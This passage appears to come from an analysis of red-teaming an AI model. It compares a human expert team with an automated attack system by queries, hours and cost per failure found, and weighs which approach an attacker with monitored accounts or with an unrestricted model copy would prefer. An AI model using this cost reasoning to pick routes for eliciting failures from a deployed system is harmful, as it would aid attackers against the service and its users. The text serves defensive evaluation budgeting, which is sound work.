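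A real attacker may need only one failure, so none of these figures suits a claim about real attackers. At a constant rate, the human team finds one failure after about 167 queries and 17 expert hours, and the machine finds one after 25,000 queries. An attacker with a few accounts on a monitored service would have a better chance with the human team's approach, but one with unrestricted access to a copy of the model and a machine that someone else has built would probably choose the machine.

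The figures also can't show which search idea is better. That would require the machine's results after 2,000 queries and results from a human team that had spent as much on preparation as the machine's builders did.

To learn how badly the target can fail, the developer should run both the human team and the machine. The first joint campaign costs $107,020 and finds between 20 and 32 distinct failures, depending on how many they both find. If they find none in common, the 12 that the human team finds are worth paying for even in a year when the machine is far cheaper per failure.
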